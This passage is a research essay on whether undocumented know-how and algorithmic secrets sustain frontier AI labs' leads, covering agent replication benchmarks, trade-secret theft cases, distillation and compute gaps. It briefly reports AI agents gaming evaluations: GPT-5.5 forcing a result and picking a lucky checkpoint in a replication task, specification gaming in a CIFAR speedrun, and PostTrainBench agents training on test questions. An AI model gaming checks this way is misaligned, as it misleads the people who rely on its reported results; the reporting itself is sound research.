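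The researchers had prepared the hints from the actual code changes and checked them, so the agents had the information but mostly lacked the ability to use it. One record depended on a PyTorch feature that may have been too new to be in the models' training data. When the researchers added the feature's documentation to the prompt, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10% to 6%. The drop is small, but it illustrates Duguid's objection that a codebook is useless to someone who can't read it.

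The agents did much worse when they had to build on their own work. Starting from the original program, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. When it then had to add the second improvement to its own version of the first, it recovered only about 20% of the second speed-up, compared with 60% when it started from the human record. It recovered none of the third. A laboratory that reimplements a competitor's advances one after another could accumulate errors in the same way, though a good team would notice them and go back to fix them.

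### Tacit knowledge as a list of resources

Li and colleagues built Collins's relational, somatic and collective knowledge into the design of an agent, PaperRepro. They treat a reproduction as a set of decisions, such as which loss to use or how to prepare the data, and ask what an agent needs to get each decision right. Let $R_0$ be the paper alone. $R_1$ adds the papers it cites and their code, $R_2$ adds the errors, logs and scores from running an attempt, and $R_3$ adds the code of many similar papers and the results of running it. Write $R \vdash_A \phi$ if agent $A$ can correctly settle decision $\phi$ with resources $R$. The tacit knowledge behind a paper is then

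$$K = \{\phi : R_0 \nvdash_A \phi \ \text{ and } \ R_3 \vdash_A \phi\}.$$

Each of the three kinds consists of the decisions that the agent can settle after one more step up this ladder but not before.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers from 2025 or later about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the scores of the agent's program and the official program, as a percentage of the larger score. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, while AutoReproduce, the best of five other agents, averaged 34.72%. All six agents used Claude Opus 4.5. They then removed one part of PaperRepro at a time.

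| Part removed | Kind of knowledge it was meant to recover | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Comparison with the code of cited papers | Relational | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Running the program and correcting it | Somatic | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Notes from practice on similar papers | Collective | 36.9% | 38.7% |

A fourth part, which selects the most relevant cited papers, also mattered a great deal because the others depend on it. The notes came from practice on 191 training papers. Without them, PaperRepro did slightly worse than AutoReproduce, whose gaps averaged 33% and 36% in these two fields. PaperRepro's advantage therefore depended on practice that AutoReproduce had not had.

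Li and colleagues use "somatic" for details such as the order of dimensions in an array, safeguards against numerical errors, and the training schedule, whereas Collins used it for skills like balancing. An author could have stated any of these details in a sentence, so Collins would call them relational. The table shows that running a program and fixing what breaks is very valuable, but a decision that an agent can settle this way need not involve a skill that is hard to put into words. The ability to look at a log and guess what went wrong is closer to Collins's idea, and in the formula it is part of the agent, $A$, rather than the resources. A better agent can settle more decisions from the same paper, so whether an omission is tacit knowledge depends on the reader.

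The meaning of "collective" has changed even more. For Collins, collective tacit knowledge was the kind that nobody could yet make explicit, but PaperRepro writes it down as a set of notes. Writing these notes is ordinary codification of habits the field had left in its code. Notes from one model also helped others, with average gains of 9.4% to 13.2%. The definition of $K$ also leaves out every decision that an agent still can't settle with $R_3$, so a laboratory's most closely guarded method would not count as tacit knowledge here if no similar public code contained it.

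Another difficulty is that PaperRepro gets feedback on how far its score is from the target and keeps revising until the gap is small enough, so it works directly on the quantity that the test measures. A human follower can also aim for a published score. Either could reach the score with a method different from the paper's, which would be emulation. Experts who read the programs rated PaperRepro's 8.49 out of 10 for fidelity and completeness, against 6.23 for AutoReproduce's, so PaperRepro was probably doing more than matching numbers.

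More than 70% of the code in PaperRepro's first drafts for recommendation and time series was copied or adapted from cited papers. In these fields, much of what a paper omits is available in other researchers' repositories. A company copying an unpublished frontier method has no such repositories to consult.

### Practising replication

Another approach is to make agents better at filling the gaps in papers. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) at the company Inherent removed results figures from 100 well-known papers to make a set of 310 tasks called Replica. In each task, an agent has an hour and a seventh of an H200 chip to reproduce one missing figure. It often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim, which takes some understanding of what the claim depends on.

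Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model trained on these tasks with a variant of GRPO. It can hand the programming to GPT-5.5, so it mainly learns to decide what to try and when to reject the result. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the test tasks, which came from uses of AI in science. It beat them on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on those tasks.

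One task was to reproduce a 2002 result in which a network learns to generate regular pulses. Both Faraday and GPT-5.5 failed to train the network at first. Faraday's programming assistant proposed setting the network's parameters by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, pushed the network towards the answer with special starting values and extra loss terms, then picked a saved copy that happened to show the right pattern. Its figure might have looked fine to someone who didn't read the code.

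Falck and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement from written advice. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 studied GPT-5.5's attempts and rewrote its instructions. The final version identified the specific mistakes but barely improved the results. This is a small, measurable example of Polanyi's point, because practice taught something that a description of the mistakes did not. Better instructions might still have worked. Unlike a laser builder's skill, Faraday's can be passed on without personal contact, by copying its parameters.

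The size of Faraday's advantage depends on the model that marked the attempts. Falck and colleagues compared the model's rankings with those of human experts and found that they agreed on about 60% of pairs on average (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.19), where guessing would give 50%. Two experts agreed with each other on about 65%. The researchers had chosen tasks on which two versions of the marker disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Experts preferred Faraday's work in 29 of 41 cases, but this comparison included only cases where the marker already strongly favoured it.

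Every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers suggest that the models' training data contained less about these papers and that newer experiments are harder to scale down. If the first explanation is right, part of an agent's apparent skill at filling gaps comes from years of public discussion of the older papers, which wouldn't be available to someone trying to copy a method published last month.

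### When the idea is missing too

Reproduction starts from an idea that somebody has already shown to work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test that withheld the idea and asked agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars of computer time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models already knew of the method, so for them the test was partly one of reproduction. They did better but still did not match the method's gain.

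Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. It had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and a separate computing budget. The original papers' authors reviewed and rejected both attempts, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers could have been biased because they knew an agent had done the work and had their own answers in mind. But the agents also repeatedly rejected the drafts in their own reviews.

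The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one software bug. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents had trouble interpreting the results. They began with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When reviews pointed out fundamental problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

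These agents were bad at judging which small experiments to trust, which is also the skill human researchers have found hardest to write down. This weakness matters less in reproduction, because the published result gives the agent a reason to keep trying.

Agents do much better at invention when a program can score every attempt. Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts at a version of the GPT-2 contest, some lasting eight days, and Kirgis and colleagues count this among the cases where agents beat the human baseline. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition, where Claude Fable 5 brought in new ideas while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings. However, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the pace of records in either contest by August, even though language models helped set some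 of the recent ones.

### Cheap trials and expensive ones

This evidence could mean that much supposedly tacit knowledge is easy to rediscover by trial and error. PaperRepro's gap grew most when it could not run and correct its programs. In a compression test by Vals AI's *RSI Index*, Claude Fable 5.2 had one H100 chip, 24 hours and no internet access. Its program came within 0.6% of the size achieved by a published one, at a cost of $443. Most of the lines missing from the invented recipe at the start are settings an agent could find the same way.

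The other reading is that these tasks are too small to involve the knowledge that matters. The 56-day Olmo 3 run used nearly ten million times as much chip time as one Replica task. An agent can repeat a Replica task ten times in less than two chip-hours, but ten consecutive runs like Olmo 3's would take a year and a half. Trial and error on small models helps only with faults that also appear in small models. The problem with OLMoE's starting values appeared only after long training, so an agent with an hour would not have found it.

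Each reading seems right about a different kind of knowledge. The experiments are good evidence that missing settings and the need for ordinary debugging do little to prevent replication when a trial takes little compute and a published score shows whether it worked. They hardly test large runs. PostTrainBench comes a little closer to what companies do by asking agents to post-train small models whose developers have also post-trained them. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, the best agent in early 2026 scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the developers' own versions. But the agents had a time limit, so the gap reflects limited effort as well as missing knowledge, and some agents cheated by training on the test questions.

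A leading laboratory can use the same agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's researchers use Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Cai and colleagues point out that public papers and repositories leave out failed experiments and debugging, and they had to generate about 34,000 artificial records of agents at work to train their own models. OpenAI has real records, including records of past failures, that an agent inside the company could learn from. A laboratory trying to catch up may rent the same agent without getting those records, and if it rents Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's filters may block requests for help with frontier training.

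## A few stealable secrets or diffuse know-how?

A rival that can rent OpenAI's agents but has none of its research records might try to steal the records. How much the rival would gain depends on where OpenAI's advantage comes from. If most of it comes from a few compact ideas, one indiscreet conversation could reveal most of them, but if it comes from thousands of small choices by many people, the rival would need nearly all the files and probably some of the staff.

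The difference can be stated in a form that researchers can test. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Suppose that a leader has $n$ insights its rival lacks, and that insight $i$ divides the compute needed for a given result by $g_i$. If the savings multiply, the leader's total advantage is

$$G = g_1 \times g_2 \times \dots \times g_n,$$

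and the share that comes from insight $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\log g_i}{\log G}.$$

The shares add up to 1. The largest two or three make up most of that total if the few-secrets view is right, and very little of it if the diffuse view is right. For example, a tenfold advantage could come from two insights that each contribute a factor of 3.2, or from about 47 that each contribute a factor of 1.05. A thief who learned two of the insights would get the whole tenfold advantage in the first case and a factor of 1.1 in the second.

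The number of insights is separate from how long each takes to explain. Each of the 47 small ones might fit in a single sentence.

### The case for a few secrets

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking the American government to help protect companies like his from industrial espionage, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but few people are better placed to know what such secrets are worth.

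Amodei's remark supports the few-secrets view less than it seems to. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, so a trick that saved 2% of that would be worth $100 million, and a company could have 50 such secrets. Amodei was describing how short the secrets are, and he spoke of "many". In the same conversation, he said that DeepSeek, like its American competitors, had spent billions on the research and effort around its model, a claim that fits the diffuse view better.

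Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that if American laboratories kept their algorithmic secrets, the advantage could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He has also answered the objection that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, arguing that Chinese laboratories can learn the engineering of large training runs themselves and that the recipe they would use is short enough to explain in a conversation.

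Amodei estimated that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of ten is 20 months of progress, and a factor of 100 is a little over three years. Aschenbrenner's figures therefore hold only if rivals find almost none of the same ideas for that long, but DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics after four months.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the most careful treatment in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND based on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. They judge that there is no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, though nobody scored a list of insights on both to check. The attention mechanism in the Transformer, for instance, is simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party. Their judgement also leaves open how many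 valuable insights a laboratory has at any one time.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. The first four in the table affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it. The two examples are not theirs. One is the rule DeepMind published in 2022, that developers should train smaller models on more text than they had been. The other is the software and working practice that keep thousands of chips training together.

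| Property | Balance of model size and text | Keeping a large cluster running |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much information is it? | One sentence or a short formula | Tens of thousands of lines of code, plus procedures |
| Access: who needs it for their work? | Everyone who plans a training run | Many engineers, each mostly for one part |
| Medium: where is it? | A memo, a settings file, people's memories | Code, logs, repair guides, people's habits |
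| Observability: can outsiders detect it? | Partly, because a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run | Hardly at all |
| Transferability: does it work elsewhere? | For nearly any language model | Partly, but much of it depends on particular chips and networks |
| Shelf life: how long does it stay valuable? | Until another laboratory runs similar experiments | Parts expire with each generation of chips |

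The rule about model size is much easier to steal than cluster software, and more useful to a thief, since cluster software is harder to use elsewhere. But the rule is also easier to rediscover, so stealing it might only let a rival have it sooner. Many insights are both stealable secrets and diffuse know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documents and in its developers' heads, and a thief may need only one of the three.

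### What a stolen recipe needs

A thief can run a model immediately after stealing its weights, but has to build something with a stolen insight. The insight can then be used again in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the method before its publication would still have had to train its own models, but could have made all of them much more useful.

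That holds only for a rival with enough compute, data and engineering talent. A weaker rival might sell the secret or use it to fix a single shortcoming. Theft therefore helps most when the thief is already close behind, but a close follower is also the most likely to find the same idea on its own. Stealing the secret saves such a follower the time it would have needed to make the discovery itself, which may be months.

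Practitioners' accounts mostly support the diffuse view. DeepSeek's founder thinks copying is costly even without secrets, and OpenAI's Josh McGrath credits good data and reward signals more than new optimisation methods. Marin's failing run is harder to fit to either view. A small change, QK-Norm, rescued it, which fits the few-secrets view, but the change was not secret and the team already knew about it.

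### Secrets in court

Criminal and civil cases give a rare look at what companies say people have taken from them. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential AI Technology*. The pages described Google's chips, the systems built around them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding had ambitious plans for this broad body of knowledge. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) quotes a document about Google's platform from the company he founded in Shanghai: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

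His lawyers' argument fits the diffuse view. They told the jury that much of the technology was already in Google's patents, and that the copied information had little economic value apart from the billions Google had spent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*. In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

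In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

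MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarises a filing made before the sentencing, in which the defence cited the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company off the ground. Thousands of pages about one of the world's best training systems were not enough for him to succeed. But his case is weak evidence about the documents' value, because the FBI seized his devices in January 2024, when the company was less than a year old, and he never had the money or staff of a large laboratory. The same pages might have been far more useful to an established chipmaker.

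Musk's company xAI has accused OpenAI of benefiting from both specific secrets and broader know-how. In 2025 it sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he took confidential information about its Grok models. It then sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how to build data centres quickly. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to file a new version.

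### How concentrated the gains have been

Court records show what somebody thought was worth taking, but little about how much each item contributes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure the contributions of published methods. They started with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

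They removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and found that most were worth less than a factor of two. They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older architecture, at several sizes, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Their results, extended to 2023 levels of compute, break down as follows.

| Change | Factor saved | Share of the total |
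|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The factors multiply to about 3,360, and two changes account for 88% of that on the logarithmic scale defined above. The earlier estimate was 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even if that factor came entirely from tiny improvements, the same two changes would account for about 72% of the 22,000.

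These numbers are extrapolated a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in how fast the Transformer's advantage grows would change the 352 figure a lot. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total saving was a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results. They ran no experiments on data or reinforcement learning. They also point out that some changes mainly make training steadier, a benefit their measure mostly misses, and much of the know-how in large runs is for keeping training steady.

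A bigger difficulty is that both of the large gains were public. Every leading laboratory uses some version of the Transformer, so it can't explain why one is ahead of another. The same goes for the balance of model size and text. The remaining gain in the table, a factor of 2.6, comes from a mixture of smaller changes. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured gains also depend heavily on the choice of comparison. In a series of mixture-of-experts models trained on ever more compute, efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

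The history of the field therefore supports the view that progress comes from a few key ideas, but it doesn't show that a few secrets explain one laboratory's lead over another today. Such a lead is possible, though. At the compute levels of 2017, the Transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold, so a company that had kept it secret would have had an enormous advantage from an idea that can be described on one page.

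An idea like that would not necessarily take much compute to find, either. Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly a day's work for one H100. The experiments for one version of multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, took nearly 10,000 times as much. About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed on eight H100s.

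Recognising a good idea can be more expensive. If a method's advantage grows with compute, it may look unimpressive in a small test, and a laboratory has to pay for a larger one without knowing whether the method will do better. A tip that the method works well at full scale could spare a rival that risk, even if the method itself has been published.

Barnett did not estimate how much each innovation contributed, so the length of the list is not evidence that the gains are evenly spread. He classifies 16 of the 36 as ways of using chips more efficiently or dividing the training among them. Of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek, and he thinks even that may overstate DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. Most of the published recipe was thus available to everybody. The list leaves out post-training and anything that closed laboratories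 have kept to themselves, which is where a decisive secret would most likely be.

The KataGo experiments come closer to measuring one developer's advantage over another. Wu's six improvements together gave a factor of 9.1, and the largest, a factor of 1.65, accounted for only 23% of the combined gain on a log scale. Each improvement can be described in a sentence. A thief who learned the best two would have gained a factor of 2.6, which is useful but well short of 9.1.

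If one of today's laboratories leads another, its lead probably resembles KataGo's more than the lead a secret Transformer would have given. It would consist of dozens of ideas, most of them easy to explain and a few much more valuable than the rest, together with engineering that nobody could pass on in a conversation. Reasoning models were a recent exception. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning improved performance as much as using about ten times the pre-training compute, though the models cost more to run. A gain that large could give a laboratory a lead based on a few secrets, but this one was easy to observe, and OpenAI gave competitors the main clue when it announced o1.

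### What secrecy costs

If a company's lead consisted of two ideas, the company could confine them to a few trusted people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that guarding a few obviously valuable assets will be enough, and recommend dividing a laboratory into compartments whose members see only what they need. They describe five levels of protection, of which the lowest two are ordinary good practice. The highest two would change how researchers work and might require government help.

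They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and wants to know how another team's recipe responds to different data mixtures. At the third level, a member of that team writes her a summary that omits the recipe's techniques and settings. At the fifth, the two teams work in separate secure facilities, and she does not know who is on the other team.

This would make it much harder for a spy to collect the whole recipe. It would also prevent the kind of contact through which laser builders and the Glasgow physicists learned what they had been missing. Dr. Chen can ask only about what she already suspects is important, and the person writing the summary has to guess what she needs. If the other team's recipe works only because of the way its members habitually shuffle the data, neither she nor the summary's writer may ever find out.

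## Does know-how keep a lead alive?

Dividing a laboratory into compartments slows down its own researchers, so it makes sense only if know-how is what keeps competitors behind. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Published papers are not enough to reproduce the leader's results.
2. What the papers leave out makes a large difference to a model's abilities.
3. This knowledge reaches rivals more slowly than the leader adds to it.
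4. Rivals have no other way to match the leader's models.
5. Rivals do not have enough extra compute to manage without the knowledge.

A leader could stay ahead even if some of these were false, for example because it owned far more chips, but then its know-how would not be the reason for its lead.

### What papers leave out, and how much it matters

There is good evidence that papers alone are not enough to replicate a system. Minigo's developers misread how to value an untried move, Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was far worse than the original, and a strong team that applied DeepSeek's basic method scored 30% where DeepSeek had reported 47%. For the newest commercial models, rivals don't have a paper of that kind. Still, in each of the three cases above, some follower had a comparable system within a year.

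The missing knowledge can matter a great deal, especially in post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but very different abilities. o3 scores about 18 points higher on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. That gap equals about 13 months of progress at the best models' recent rate of 16.6 points a year. Some of the gap came from the extra compute that o3 used in reinforcement learning and in answering, so a follower would need that compute as well as the know-how.

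Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two stages of training for 19 open-weight reasoning models. He fitted the formula

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{pre-training loss} + c \times \text{release date},$$

where $c$ measures how much models improve each year when their pre-training loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss, presumably mostly better post-training. This supports the premise that such know-how matters. It also shows that the followers have been acquiring it, since most of these models come from companies that are behind the leaders.

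### How far behind the followers are

A lead does not have to either grow or disappear. Suppose that a leader makes $a$ discoveries a month, and that each discovery its rivals lack has a chance $\lambda$ of reaching them in any month. The number they lack, $G$, then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = a - \lambda G,$$

and settles at $a/\lambda$, which is $1/\lambda$ months of the leader's work. If the leader makes ten discoveries a month and each takes four months on average to get out, its rivals will always lack about 40 of them and stay four months behind. If the leader starts making 20 a month, they will lack 80 but still be four months behind. So knowledge has to spread more slowly than the leader adds to it only while the lead is growing. A lead can last indefinitely even if every secret gets out, but it will be short if secrets get out quickly.

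Measured leads are short. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag since that date averaged four months, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must score higher than the older model, rather than just score close enough that the difference could be noise.

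More recent figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index. It found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the company itself was about 52 days behind by this measure.

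The true lag may be longer. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Some abilities also spread more slowly than others. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open-weight model for hacking and computer security matches the leading models of six or seven months earlier. None of these comparisons can include the stronger models that leading companies have not released.

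The lag may also be growing. If the best open-weight models keep gaining 13.3 points a year and the best models overall keep gaining 16.6, the lag will grow slowly, by about 2.4 months each year. But the difference between the two rates is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the open-weight rate.

Open-weight developers are not the leaders' closest rivals, however. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning, and took the lead on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's models made a similar jump only in late 2025, then overtook OpenAI's. nostalgebraist suspects that the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, caused both jumps but came later at Anthropic. If that is right, and if Anthropic had its own reasoning model two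 weeks after o1, as rumoured, the company took weeks to get the method working and about a year to get the full benefit. Although OpenAI still lost its lead, that year is the best sign here that a lack of know-how can hold back even a rich and expert rival. A shortage of chips or different priorities could also explain the delay.

### Copying answers and downloading weights

A rival doesn't have to learn how the leader trained its model if it can learn from the model's answers. In distillation as researchers originally defined it, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities $q$ that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible next token, by lowering

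$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p_\theta(x).$$

A competitor that uses a commercial model normally sees only the text the model produces, not all the probabilities, so it trains on that text with the ordinary loss. People now call this distillation too.

Distilling a model into a smaller one takes little text. Epoch AI calculates that the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 contained about 4 billion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, not far below R1's 79.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 28.9%, so the student model still has to be reasonably large.

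How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. For the same models, Epoch AI found that distillation reduced compute several-fold on difficult science questions and more than a hundredfold on a set of mathematics problems. It calls the evidence for a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities patchy. Part of that evidence is that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Olmo 3 was trained, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound. Another part is that people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although GPT-5 mini does worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

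Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax suggests how heavily companies may be training on competitors' outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each came to about 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggests, that is 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its small models. Lambert thinks this much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But Anthropic is a competitor, and outsiders can't easily check its figures. People have compared the words that models overuse to try to trace which learned from which, and concluded that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's, and does not know how much weight to give such evidence.

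Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September 2026 American companies were warning the authorities about distillation, and China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. A company can block accounts that send it millions of suspicious questions, but it is harder to stop a rival from buying conversations that other people have already had with the model.

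Distillation cannot by itself put a follower ahead, because the follower's model learns from one that the leader has already released. The leader can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers. Distillation therefore brings a follower close to parity with the leader's last public model.

Open weights make it even easier to gain an ability without the know-how. Anyone with enough chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and other developers can do their own post-training on it. Moonshot benefits too, because other companies can supply computing power that it lacks. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, because it had run out of capacity. It planned to release the weights a week later, which would let other companies run the model for customers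 Moonshot had to turn away.

Whether a three-month-old model counts as parity depends on its use. Interconnects argues that open models lower the price of a task once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. A firm that summarises documents can probably wait three months, but an army or a criminal looking for unknown software flaws may not want to.

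### Ten times the compute

The remaining premise is that rivals can't make up for missing knowledge with more chips. This is clearly true of Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The premise is less clearly true of Google, Meta and xAI. xAI caught up with the leading companies in under two years, largely by building an enormous computing cluster.

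Epoch AI doubts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could keep up by borrowing the leader's ideas, which economists call a spillover, partly because spillovers run both ways. A leader can learn more from DeepSeek's papers than DeepSeek can from the leader's, since DeepSeek publishes more. Researchers also move in both directions. If both sides gain equally from an idea, the leader still has ten times the compute.

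Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would have to train its own, which might take three months, and the leader would keep progressing in the meantime. As a rough guide to the size of spillovers, Epoch AI cites a study of firms in general, which found that a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research. Market value is a poor proxy for compute, but an effect of that size would hardly offset a tenfold disadvantage.

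Some methods, such as the Transformer, also save more compute in larger runs, so a follower with less compute would gain less from them than the leader does, even after copying them perfectly.

Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though it doesn't rule out the possibility. This conclusion makes know-how less important to the argument, because if the leader would stay ahead of MiniMax even after publishing everything it knew, its secrets aren't what keeps MiniMax behind.

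### What a few months are worth

Leads in time and leads in compute are easier to compare in the same unit. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by $g$ every year, a lead of $m$ months is worth a factor of

$$g^{m/12}$$

in compute. Estimates of $g$ from language models of 2012 to 2023 are usually around 3. (The 22,000-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues started from comes to about 2.5 a year.) A six-month lead is then worth $3^{0.5} \approx 1.7$ times the compute. To turn a tenfold compute gap into months, the formula runs the other way:

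$$12 \times \frac{\log 10}{\log 3} \approx 25.$$

By this estimate, six months of extra know-how is a much smaller advantage than having ten times as many chips. A rival could make up for the six months by spending 70% more on compute, while a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about two years of improvements in algorithms to match today's leading model.

Followers have been much faster than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute of GPT-5. The formula gives a wait of about 27 months for a reduction that large, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, against GPT-5's 150.0. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and the two scores are well within each other's margins of error. Similarly, R1 came out four months after o1 and used roughly a tenth of the compute, if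 Epoch AI's equally speculative figure for o1 is right.

Distillation and tuning to the tests may each account for part of the difference. Algorithms may also now be improving more than threefold a year.

### A faster pace since early 2026

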